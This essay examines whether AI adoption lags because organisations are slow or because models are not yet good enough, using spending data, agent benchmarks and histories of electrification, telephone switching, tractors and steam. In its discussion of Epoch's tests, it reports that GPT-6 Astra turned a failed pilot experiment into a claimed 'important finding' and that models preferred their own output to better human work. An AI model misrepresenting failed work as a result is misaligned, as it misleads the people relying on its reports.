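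A small group of firms uses AI far more than the rest. In October, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, about the price of a chatbot subscription. Firms in the top 10 per cent spent $801 per employee, and those in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200, more than 600 times the median. The top 1 per cent account for 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses on Ramp. Most of these heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

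Spending is an imperfect guide to use, partly because prices keep changing. The average price of a million tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, fell by 21 per cent in a single month, so a firm whose bill stays the same may be using AI much more than before. Some heavy spenders may also be buying AI for their customers. A reader commented under Ramp's post that a start-up selling AI inside its own product would show enormous spending per employee even if its staff barely used AI.

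Most business customers may well not use the newest models, as Maya Mikhailov told PYMNTS, but most of the money goes to the most capable and expensive model families, because a few customers spend so much. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in July, a month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the best model on the market, it made up only 6 per cent of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought. Ramp attributes this to the price. By October, however, the most capable and expensive families of models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending.

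### What models can do on realistic work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance jobs from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

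When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than eight months later. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new top score of 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

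Some of the earlier part of that rise came from better use of the models. For the runs with Fable 5, the Center let agents operate desktop software and work on a project for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticised each draft until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The published scores do not separate the effect of this set-up from that of the new models. This matters for a halt because developers might still be free to improve the software around a model.

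The index leaves out much of what makes paid work difficult. It draws on only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes jobs that involve dealing directly with the client, so every project arrives with a complete brief. But the scoring is all or nothing, so an agent gets no credit for a draft that a designer could finish in an hour.

Epoch AI ran a different test, based on its own employees' work. Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graders marked the results against the criteria Epoch applies to its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average in the October results. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, according to *How good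 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

A model that meets most of the criteria can still get the main thing wrong. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of the outputs, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. In November, the models still relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

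Messy office work looked even harder in a June benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its tasks imitate projects lasting several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5, the best model in the test, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of tasks. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so this score is probably out of date.

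### Unused ability or missing reliability

These results support an objection to the first premise. Much of the apparent overhang may consist of tasks that models can do in a test but not reliably enough for practical use. If so, firms are not neglecting a useful tool, and they could not gain the missing ability by reorganising.

Ordinary benchmarks probably exaggerate what AI systems can do. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Benchmarks can also miss large differences between models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, yet they finished 17 points apart on its real tasks. Automated grading can exaggerate ability too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The AI judge passed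 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent.

A little arithmetic shows why unreliable ability is worth so little. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for a price H, or first try an agent and hire the freelancer only if the agent fails. If running the agent and checking its work costs c, and the agent succeeds with probability p, trying it first saves money only when

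pH > c

For the median project on the Remote Labor Index, H is $200. At the success rate of October 2025, a client could afford to spend at most $5 on running the agent and checking its work. The limit rises to about $32 at a success rate of 15.8 per cent and about $83 at 41.3 per cent. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing on each project, so even in mid-2026 a client could easily have lost money by trying it first. These limits assume that success is equally likely at every project price and that a failed attempt is worthless, which is too harsh when a freelancer can repair it. Still, clients were mostly right to ignore agents in October 2025, though doing so now may waste money.

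Most of today's unused ability on this kind of work is recent. The best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the share of firms using AI rose by a few percentage points in the Census data and by about ten in Ramp's. The first premise is therefore more plausible than it was when Mollick was writing about GPT-4-class models, but much of the unused ability also came from the kind of progress that a halt would stop.

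Reliability is a smaller obstacle for some harmful uses. A fraudster who sends out a thousand fake insurance claims doesn't have to check them, and the insurer does much of the work of sorting them out. In the formula, c is close to zero, so even a model that usually fails can be worth using.

Those who think the overhang is real reply that some users already get large gains from the same models that others find disappointing. The National cites OpenAI research in which the heaviest users of OpenAI's business products used many more of the models' capabilities, on more tasks, than the median employee, and reported much larger productivity gains. Three-quarters of the workers in OpenAI's survey said that AI let them do tasks they previously could not. If everyone can buy the same model, the difference may lie in how people use it. Microsoft takes this view in an essay that cites Ethan Mollick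 and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and blames the gap on a lack of the permissions, data and record systems that AI needs to fit into ordinary work.

The spending of the top 1 per cent partly supports the reply. At October's rate, these firms pay about $122,000 a year per employee, which few would keep paying if they got nothing for it. But most are technology companies that use AI largely for engineering, where models are strong and a programmer can often test the result within minutes. Their experience shows that other software firms could probably do much more with the same models, though it is weak evidence of what a hotel or a building contractor could do.

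Small businesses give a more varied sample but raise the same difficulty. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 68 per cent of frequent users reported growing revenue in 2025, against 37 per cent of businesses that rarely or never used AI. PYMNTS warns that the figures do not show that AI caused the growth, and growing firms may have more money and more reason to try new tools. In the four-country survey, however, about 89 per cent of firms said that AI had not affected their productivity between 2023 and 2025. Either slow organisations or inadequate models could explain this result, which predates the best models of 2026.

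Use seems to trail ability most clearly in work where a person reads the result anyway, such as drafting, searching and summarising documents. Mistakes in this work are easy to catch, and firms already use AI for these tasks more than for any others, but most users still do only one or two of them a day with AI. The evidence for a gap is much weaker for whole projects. The best model still fails on more than half of the jobs in one test set, whose makers chose them partly because an agent could attempt them without talking to the client.

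### Telling slow organisations from inadequate models

The most informative comparison would be between firms that use the same model for the same work but organise that work differently. If two insurers gave their claims departments the same model and one got five times as much out of it after rewriting its procedures, the model was good enough and the other insurer was slow to adapt. If both got little from it however they arranged the work, the model's limitations would be the more likely cause. Most published comparisons mix industries, models and budgets, so they cannot separate these two explanations.

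Better-run firms might be more likely to reorganise, which would make reorganising look more useful than it is. An employer could avoid this problem by choosing at random which teams reorganise first. Microsoft put product teams through a three-week programme called Camp AIR, with coaches, shared AI tools and time away from normal deadlines to work out new ways of working. Had it chosen the order at random, the teams still waiting would have been a good comparison group, because they had the same employer and access to the same models. The essay describes the programme but gives no measurements of its effect.

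The opposite comparison keeps the organisation fixed and changes the model, as in a small example from Epoch. Its test used to include making basic charts, but Epoch dropped the task once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Its staff study AI and were already looking for work to hand over to it, so organisational inertia is a poor explanation for why they didn't automate the step earlier, or for why they still do other tasks themselves.

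Customer service, by contrast, may be a case where use trailed ability. According to Ramp, customer-service teams accounted for 0.8 per cent of the AI spending it could classify in June and 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian thinks this sort of work suits cheap, fast models better than the most capable ones. If the teams are using models no better than those on sale a year earlier, the ability had gone unused, although falling prices could also explain the delay. If they adopted AI only when a better model passed their trials, earlier models were not good enough. Records of which model each team uses, and of how earlier trials went, would help to distinguish these explanations.

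A company with many similar branches could test both explanations at once by giving some branches a better model, some a redesigned process, some both, and some neither. It might well find that each change does little alone but the two together do a great deal, because few managers would rebuild a department around a system that fails a third of the time. In that case, some of what looks like slow management would be a sensible response to unreliable models.

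## How long earlier technologies took, and why

Frank Sprague put the first efficient electric motor for factories on sale in 1885, but American manufacturing didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s. Electricity is a useful test of the idea that deployment takes years of organisational change, because historians can compare what each decade's motors could do with what factory owners did with them, a comparison nobody can yet make for AI.

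In the late 1980s, economists could not understand why productivity was growing slowly despite rapid innovation in computing. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 might have made the same complaint about electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting by then, two decades after Edison patented the light bulb. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of factory power and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

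### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, a typical factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, while leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, where the belts could reach them. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

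Factories began using electricity in about 1883, but at first owners only replaced the engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts through the same belts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but nobody on the factory floor had to work differently.

During the 1890s some factory owners switched to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own electric motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 such motors by 1892. A department could now run or stop on its own, and an architect could put workshops in separate wings. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the coal savings cut total costs by less than 1 per cent, which gave owners little reason to scrap a working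 steam engine.

The larger gains came with unit drive, a separate motor on every machine. It usually cost more to install, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, and a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. But it eliminated the shafts and belts, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, let in daylight, control speeds precisely and extend a building without stopping production. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and the factories that reported results were probably the successful ones, but other engineers of the time also thought these gains mattered far more than the savings on coal.

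The factory buildings changed last. Their walls no longer had to hold up tons of shafting, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the new factories of the 1920s as lighter, single-storey structures in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next.

The table sets electricity's share of factory power beside two measures of productivity, using Devine's figures. Both indexes stand at 100 in 1879.

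| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

By 1919 more than half of factory power was electric, yet output per hour had grown by only 12 per cent in ten years, slightly less than in the decade before. Over the next ten years output per hour grew by 72 per cent, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. Anyone who measured adoption by electricity's share of factory power would have expected these gains much too early, because many of the motors were still turning line shafts.

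How much of the surge came from unit drive is less certain. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each system, so Devine infers from trade journals, textbooks and machine designs that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War. David and Wright found that the industries that electrified most in the 1920s also tended to gain most in output per unit of capital, but they attribute part of the surge to the end of mass immigration. Industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better.

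### What the factories were waiting for

David and Wright's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. A plant built around shafts might have decades of use left, and an owner who tore it down early lost that value. Electricity companies therefore found it easier to sell complete unit-drive systems to firms putting up new buildings than to firms with their own steam engines. Widespread rebuilding did not happen until the investment boom of the 1920s.

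That supports the claim that organisations need time. But factory owners were also waiting for better equipment. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to take a motor directly, and one engineer complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign. Electricity was expensive too. In 1909 most factory motors ran on power generated in the factory. The growing power companies, helped by large steam turbines, did not overtake factories' own generation until the following decade.

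According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the real price of electric power fell by 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8 per cent a year from 1902 to 1912 and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Between 1902 and 1920 it fell by nearly four-fifths.

A halt in AI development need not stop all progress of this kind. Under the halt Guthmann describes, engineers could still make inference cheaper, much as power companies did with electricity, and software firms could redesign their products around existing models, much as toolmakers redesigned lathes. But electrical engineers were free to improve every part of the technology at once. How far factories would have got with only the motors and power stations of 1895 is hard to say, but it matters more for judging the effect of a halt than the forty-year delay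 does.

### How long technologies took to reach countries

People often cite electrification because it was slow, so it helps to check a broader sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

The researchers inferred when each country first used a technology from the shape of its usage curve, measured by, for example, steamship tonnage or the number of telephones. Use of a new technology tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly. If one country's curve is still steep after another's has flattened, and differences in income don't explain the gap, the first country probably started later.

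The method needs good data from the early years. A draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), reports usable estimates for 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. In that draft, the mean adoption lag was 47 years, above the median of 35 because some very slow cases raised the average. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers or the internet. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter.

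The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI because it measures the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and an AI company can offer a new model in dozens of countries on the same day. We can also learn little from it about how long firms in those countries took to reorganise.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measure separately when technologies arrived in a country and how intensively people then used them. They fitted similar curves to 25 technologies in 139 countries, where a curve further to the right means later arrival and a lower curve means less use after arrival. Technologies arrived after an average lag of 42 years, and poor countries' lags shrank towards those of rich countries over two centuries. But non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones on average,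 and this gap was wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Comin and Mestieri estimate that these differences in arrival and use account for about three-quarters of the widening of the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

The finding about depth is more relevant to AI. A technology can spread everywhere and still be used much more by some users than by others for generations. AI use today is at least consistent with that, since many firms have AI but most use it in only a few functions. The comparison isn't exact, because Comin and Mestieri studied countries, and a poor country's low use of telephones may have had little to do with how its firms were organised.

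The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, has since extended the data to mobile networks and renewable energy. In Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, the average lag is 39 years for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But recent technologies don't always have short lags. Solar power took 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954.

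Part of the shortening may be an artefact. The 4G data end in 2023, only 14 years after the network's launch, so no lag measured from them could be much longer than that, and countries that still had no 4G in 2023 have no measured lag at all. Fink and colleagues also report that developing countries now use 4G more intensively than advanced ones, which would reverse the older pattern. But they measure how many people are within reach of a 4G signal, not what people do with it.

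### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Country averages don't show what happens inside an organisation. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) follows one company, AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for a century. Its operators connected calls by hand. An automatic switch existed from 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978.

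The usual reasons companies are slow don't explain why AT&T took so long to adopt automatic switches. By the 1920s it was America's largest employer, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. It had plenty of capital, was testing automatic switches by the 1900s, and made its own equipment, so it could build exactly what it needed.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the main early obstacle was that almost everything else at AT&T depended on how operators worked. Its services, prices, billing and dealings with customers were all based on a person handling the call. A machine that only connected two lines would have disrupted much of this. AT&T had to adapt the switch and the business to each other, which took many years.

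Once AT&T began automating its telephone exchanges, it started with the large ones because of cost. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers, from 4,950 pairs among 100 subscribers to about five billion among 100,000. Manual exchanges became unmanageable in big cities, but a few operators could serve a small town well. AT&T moved to smaller exchanges as the equipment improved and the towns grew.

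So the ninety years combine several different delays. AT&T took thirty years to make its first installation. It then mechanised more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020). The remaining exchanges took almost another forty years. The middle twenty years are a better guide than the full ninety to how long a large organisation takes to deploy a machine it already knows how to use. The final delay was partly a wait for better switches, and halting their development would have made it longer.

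AT&T was also a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the way regulators set its prices encouraged spending on equipment, so regulation is unlikely to explain the delay. Still, one monopoly's experience can't show how fast competing firms would have adopted the technology.

The same paper lists technologies that spread quickly. American farmers soon took up hybrid seed corn wherever it suited local conditions, and doctors soon took up antibiotics, because both could be used without changing much else. Slower technologies required changes to many other tasks. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow Agrawal and colleagues' distinction between AI applications that fit into an existing process, such as detecting fraud in card payments, and those that need a whole new system, such as a shop that sends out goods before customers order them. A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a contract is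 using AI in the first way, while an insurer that wants AI to settle claims has a problem much closer to AT&T's, because many other tasks would have to change too.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising costs money before it brings any in, and official statistics miss much of what the money buys. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. In Feigenbaum and Gross's summary, the need for intangible investments delays the measured gains from a general-purpose technology, which take off in later years.

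Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them leave their usual work to rewrite procedures, clean up data and train the others. Output drops to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The firm is also producing ten units' worth of new procedures each year, but these aren't counted in its accounts. In the third year everyone returns to normal work, and the new procedures raise output to 112.

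Measured productivity has now jumped by 24 per cent in a single year. It is 12 per cent higher than at the start, and part of that gain is the return on 20 units of investment that the statistics never counted. Because of this omission, the firm looked less productive than it was for two years, and its improvement then looked more sudden than it was. Ignoring interest, the firm recovers its outlay after 20 months of higher output.

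If AI research had halted at the end of the second year, the jump would still have happened. Similar jumps across an economy after a halt would show only that firms were finishing work they had already started, but they could easily be mistaken for proof that the halt had done no damage, or even some good.

The J-curve is one answer to the puzzle that prompted David's comparison. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David reports that American total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity and quality of labour and capital do not explain, grew by around 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989.

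Some economists blamed the statistics, which missed improvements such as round-the-clock airline reservations. Others thought that people had oversold computers, or that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to matter. David partly accepted the statistical explanation but mainly argued that the transition was incomplete. Computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent by 1990. David thought the 1990 share was roughly comparable with the electrification of factories in the early 1900s.

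Critics replied that computers had spread much faster than motors. David answered that the share of power from motors driving machines on the factory floor had grown by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and that the computer share had grown by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. The estimates for computers only ran to 1992, though, and David projected the rest. In the years with data, the computer share grew by about 31 per cent a year, which is still close enough to the rate for motors to make the precedent worth considering.

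American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official level once they counted the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of that investment largely from firms' stock-market values, so the estimate is reliable only if investors valued those firms accurately.

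McElheran and colleagues found some direct evidence of a J-curve for AI in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production lost productivity and profits at first. Older firms lost the most, and about a third of their losses came from abandoning established ways of managing production. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster later on. Most of this AI was of a kind that predates chatbots, such as systems that inspect parts or predict breakdowns in physical plants, so an accounting firm that adopts a chatbot may lose less at first.

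The theory's weakness is that a firm at the bottom of the J-curve looks much like a firm that has wasted its money. The many executives who report no effect of AI on productivity could be running either kind of firm. David warned of the same problem with computers, since some of the experiments in any such transition fail.

David also argued that constant improvement had limited the gains from computers, because it stopped people from settling into efficient routines. In the 1980s, general-purpose software for personal computers displaced systems designed for particular jobs, and suppliers kept adding features that users then had to learn. If he was right, slower AI development might help some firms get more out of AI. But he did not measure the effect, and many offices would not have had computers at all without those improvements.

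### Where AI differs from the dynamo

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely on precedents like these in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of new methods and models from the development of products people can use. Adoption follows, and then diffusion, in which firms, social norms and laws change to accommodate the technology. Faster invention need not speed up the later stages, which depend on how quickly people and institutions can change.

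The August 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?* describes a similar sequence that ends with whole organisations adapting, which fits the factories better. By 1919 most owners had adopted electricity by any ordinary definition, but many had not yet adapted their organisations to it.

AI skips some of what made electrification slow. A factory in 1900 needed motors, wiring and a source of power, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. That removes much of the arrival lag that Comin and Hobijn measured. Installing motors was never the slowest part of electrification, though, so it may matter more that a company can change how it handles invoices without demolishing a building. Old software and old habits can also last for decades, but they are easier to replace in stages than a building is.

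New firms can also start without old processes. A legal practice founded this year can design its work around AI, just as a factory built in the 1920s could be laid out for unit drive from the start. Such firms still need time to grow. If one starts with 0.1 per cent of a market and doubles its share every year, it takes between six and seven years to reach 10 per cent. If its share grows by half each year, it takes more than eleven. Established firms may move faster once they see a newcomer taking their customers, so AI could have an effect before the newcomer is large.

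The most important difference is that AI can do some of the work of integrating itself into a business. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a model can write the code that links it to a company's database, work out what an undocumented program does and draft the new training manual. If this shortens the deployment lag from decades to a few years, earlier technologies are a much weaker guide to how long AI will take.

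How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work is technical. Suppose an insurer needs 24 months to bring AI into its claims department, half for software and data and half for negotiation, approval and retraining. If AI does the technical half ten times faster, the project still takes just over 13 months. Even if the technical work took no time, the project would take a year. Where the work is almost entirely technical, as in many software companies, the saving could be far larger.

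Faster integration could weaken the claim that a slowdown would cause little delay, because organisations would use up the potential of existing systems sooner and because faster integration may itself depend on better models. Nelson and Phelps's catch-up equation illustrates the possible size of both effects. Suppose again that practice trails a steadily advancing frontier by ten years, with organisations closing the gap at 10 per cent a year. If existing models are good enough to double that rate immediately, practice makes 77 per cent as much progress in the five years after a permanent halt as it would have made without one. This is almost the same as the 79 per cent it makes when the rate never changes. If only newer models would have doubled the rate, the figure is just 48 per cent. The doubling is an invented figure, but the comparison shows that a halt can slow deployment itself as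 well as limit what there is to deploy.

### What AI cannot easily hurry

Some obstacles have little to do with technical work. When a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to see first, someone has to be liable for harm to the patients it ranks last. An insurer covering that risk would like a record of past claims, which takes time to build up. Insuring a new technology can go smoothly when the danger is easy to understand. According to Devine, many factories with group drive got cheaper fire insurance because they no longer needed holes in the floors for belts, through which fires used to spread. A model's mistakes are harder to inspect than a building's fire hazards.

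Regulators also have to consult, write rules and hear objections. AI can help draft a rule, but that does not settle disagreements over it. In regulated industries, a company can have a finished product, such as a medical device, and still be unable to sell it until it is approved.

Workers also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced claims clerk may know which garage inflates its repair bills, or which manager must be told about a problem before it appears in a report. A model could learn some of this from observations of the work or interviews with staff, but people who expect the system to replace them have a good reason not to explain everything.

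Trust can take time for statistical reasons. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without one. At 100 cases a working day, that takes 300 working days. Running the model on old records is much quicker, but old records can't show how patients would have fared if doctors had followed different advice. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the hospital may have to start counting again, so a model that stays the same for two years is an advantage for this kind of work.

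These obstacles slow misuse much less, so the decades that factories took are a poor guide to how quickly a new kind of fraud would spread.

### How far the precedents reach

The histories of electric power and telephone switching suggest that organisations will still be working out how to use today's AI several years from now, at least where many tasks depend on one another, and that the number of users will rise well before the largest effects appear. But these histories don't establish how many years AI will take. The measured lags range from two years to more than a century, even among technologies that succeeded, and researchers chose those technologies partly because they had spread widely enough to leave good data.

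The starting dates are also uncertain. Electrification looks slower when measured from Edison's power stations than from the machine tools built for unit drive. A forecast that applies these lags to AI can change by decades depending on whether it counts from the first neural networks, from ChatGPT in 2022, or from the first agent that could be trusted to finish a job.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how technologies spread after people stop improving them. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a better version of every technology appears at every moment, and a country's lag is the age of the best version it uses. Their estimates therefore can't show how far telephones or computers would have spread if engineers had stopped improving them a few years after they first went on sale.

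## Whether adoption depends on better models

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology* (1972) that inventions improve while they spread, partly because users find out what is wrong with them. The single S-shaped curve usually used to chart a technology's spread therefore covers a series of better and better machines. Farmers who bought tractors in 1950, for example, were buying a better machine than the one their parents turned down in 1915. As Hall recounts in *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), Rosenberg added that the older technology often improves too, under pressure from its rival. Sailing ships became much more productive in the nineteenth century, which may have slowed the adoption of the steamship.

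Rosenberg's point casts doubt on the argument's third premise, that adopting AI does not require better models. Some late adopters are slow, but others are waiting for a version that suits them. If engineers had stopped improving the technology, only the slow ones would eventually have adopted it.

### If the early versions had been frozen

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors replaced most of them, but slowly, and the price of tractors doesn't explain the delay. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought far more of them. Many economists concluded that farmers had been too slow to adopt tractors. By one estimate, twice as many corn belt farmers should have had tractors in 1929 as did.

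In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Manuelli and Seshadri offer a different explanation for the slow spread of tractors. By their index, tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages also doubled in the 1940s, which made horses expensive because they need more labour than tractors. In their model, farmers always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and workers, and ignorance, habit or lack of credit never delays them. Tractors still spread slowly in the model, at close to the real pace.

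They then reran the model, holding one factor at its 1910 level each time. With wages fixed, farms in the model had about 30 per cent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, the model "severely underpredicts" the number of tractors in every decade, especially after 1940.

This shows that slow adoption of a technology is poor evidence that people are slow to take it up once it is worth using. The history of tractor design also supports this conclusion. The type of tractor that dominated until the early 1930s could not fully replace horses on a corn farm at any price, so those farms had to wait for a more versatile machine. But the model doesn't prove that farmers faced no obstacles. It leaves obstacles out, so it can't measure them, and Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its settings to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960.

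Steam power came closer to a real freeze. Crafts (2003) assembled figures for Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Before James Watt, an engine burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds, mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engines 5, and early twentieth-century engines 2. The costs in the table are mostly for a textile mill near cheap coal, in the money of the time.

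| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Yearly cost of one horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | £4.0 |

A technology can keep spreading for thirty years with little improvement where most of its customers are. Between 1800 and 1830, the cost of steam power in the textile districts did not fall, although engines in the Cornish tin mines improved. Steam horsepower per worker still grew by 3.9 per cent a year, almost as fast as the 4.2 per cent of the next two decades, when the cost fell by a third.

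Steam had little effect on the economy before 1830. In that year it supplied no more power than water did, and over the previous thirty years it had added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Between 1850 and 1870, with high-pressure engines and a railway network, it added 0.38 points. By Crafts's figures, about 95 per cent of what steam contributed between 1760 and 1910 came after 1830. Some of that would have come from building more engines of the old kind, though Crafts's method can't measure how much. An observer in 1830 who predicted that steam would keep spreading without a better engine would have been right, but would have had little idea how much growth would be lost if engines stopped improving.

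Improvement can also mean adapting a technology to its users. According to Hall, the date when hybrid seed corn arrived in each American state depended on how quickly suppliers bred seed for local conditions. The halt that Guthmann describes would allow the AI equivalents, fine-tuned models and specialised products, but it would stop the kind of improvement that tractors underwent between 1920 and 1950.

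### What changed for programmers

Programming provides the best evidence on how much adoption depends on the model, because researchers ran similar trials before and after the tools improved. The National's commentator used the first, METR's trial from early 2025, to argue that the bottleneck is organisational.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, each taking about two hours, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

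The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use it, but afterwards still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. The economists and machine-learning researchers who made forecasts expected an even larger saving.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the models in the trial are nearly two years old. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not hold for other kinds of work or later models. They also thought the same models might have helped if the programmers had used better prompts, better agent software or fine-tuning for the field. Work on all three could continue during a halt.

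METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Among those ten, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among the newcomers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, and the margin of error also included zero.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because by then many programmers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. It describes its data as very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up.

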